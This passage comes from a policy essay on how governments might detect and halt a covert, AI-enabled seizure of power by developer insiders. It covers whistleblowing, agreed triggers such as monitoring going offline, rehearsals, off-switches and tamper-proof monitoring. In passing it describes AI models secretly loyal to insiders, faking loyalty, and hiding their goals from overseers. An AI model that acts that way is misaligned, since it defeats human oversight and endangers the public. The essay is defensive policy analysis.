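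Employees might also notice a plot, since even the fictional executive needed a few of them to grant him access, and any of them could have asked why. Davidson points out that a developer keeps training records and old copies of its models, so someone with a better test could discover the loyalty five years later. He thinks that during much of the period of rapid progress, would-be plotters might think they would probably get caught.

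The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A model that can fake loyalty to the public could also be faking loyalty to them. Davidson is only partly persuaded, because a company that already trusts its model enough to sell it everywhere may not worry much more about using it in a coup. The risk of betrayal would still discourage anyone who took it seriously.

Officials can also use AI, for instance to search computer records or trace an attack. This helps if they can compare answers from several developers' models, but it is useless or worse if their only good model comes from the company they are investigating. Planned Obsolescence proposes that developers should have to sell any model they use internally, and should train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to verify both. Selling internal models would narrow the gap between the AI available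 to plotters and to everyone else, but it would also give criminals better hacking tools. Forethought prefers that developers share dangerous abilities with auditors, several branches of government and organisations that defend important systems.

### Which preparations shorten which lag

| Preparation | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers | Brings the first warning forward | Plotters can falsify reports, and AI may leave few human witnesses |
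| Government experts and a reserve of outside ones | Shortens recognition | Many of the best experts work for the developers |
| Agreed triggers | Shorten recognition and decision | Someone independent has to measure them |
| Rehearsals | Shorten decision and execution | The plan may rely on the company's help |
| Standing legal authority | Shortens decision | Officials can abuse it |
| Several suppliers, and off-switches outside the company's control | Shorten execution and delay irreversible control | Governments must install them in advance |

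The European officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues wanted thresholds agreed before a crisis. For a seizure of power, a useful trigger would be interference with a developer's own safeguards, such as monitoring going offline during training or a manager using the most capable model without logging. Both happened in the fictional executive's seizure of power. If such an event led automatically to a halt, the middling state would skip its ten days of deciding and finish in 19 days, two days before control became irreversible. More importantly, the trigger could go off during the covert phase. There would also be false alarms, because engineers switch off monitoring for innocent reasons, so the halt should be short and easy to reverse.

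Several governments have begun to rehearse for AI incidents, or have been urged to. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes how CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and AI companies tested a draft playbook for such incidents. An article in The Strategist calls for an Australian AI crisis plan and notes that the country's critical infrastructure law does not treat frontier AI computing as a risk of its own. Participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the necessary thinking.

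Rehearsing with developers makes sense for accidents and outside attacks. But if people inside the developer were plotting a coup, a plan that began with a call to its head of security might alert them. Officials would need a second way to intervene, for example through the companies that run the data centres, and should practise it without the developer.

China already requires some of the contact between officials and developers that other governments lack. Companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes this as a foundation for emergency preparedness. These requirements give officials a list of models and some experience of examining them. But the reviews cover matters such as socialist values, discrimination and reliability.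 Because they take place before release, a model that a company kept for its own use could probably go unreviewed.

Winter and Bullock (2026) make the broadest set of proposals in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate. They argue mainly that recruiting experts, setting up secure channels and writing workable laws takes years, so a government that waits for clear danger will start too late. They note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

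Much of their list is about information. Developers would report regularly to a federal agency, as a rule proposed under President Biden would have required. Winter and Bullock say complying with that rule would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. Before an emergency, agencies would set up ways to share secrets with one another. A federal law would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if the company has broken no law, which matters because some steps towards a coup may be legal. They also propose a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies, and rules with built-in triggers.

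These measures would mostly bring the first warning forward and shorten recognition. If they cut the middling state's recognition lag from 14 days to four, its total would fall from 29 days to 19, just inside the three weeks. They would do little for the slow state, which spends 126 of its 127 days on execution. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. That is reasonable, but someone still needs the authority to order a halt. A narrow power to halt models, which lapses unless a judge confirms it, would provide most of the missing authority at less risk.

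Other measures would make control harder to seize without shortening the government's delays. Winter and Bullock suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, that no single person be able to command enough autonomous weapons for a coup, and that developers secure their systems even against their own senior executives. A determined leader could remove some of these protections. But Forethought expects that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and attempts to remove the protections would give officials a warning.

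The AI Futures Project thinks that a suitably concerned government should be able to stop company insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals on its own. It recommends monitoring that nobody at the company, including the chief executive, can tamper with. The monitoring must be in place before models can hide their goals and shape their successors.

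Governments may well put off this work until something frightens them. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, because crises force quick decisions and weaken the people who would otherwise block action. It adds that the quality of those rules depends heavily on earlier preparation. Waiting for a crisis is especially risky with a covert seizure of power, because the group behind it may already be in control by the time anyone notices.
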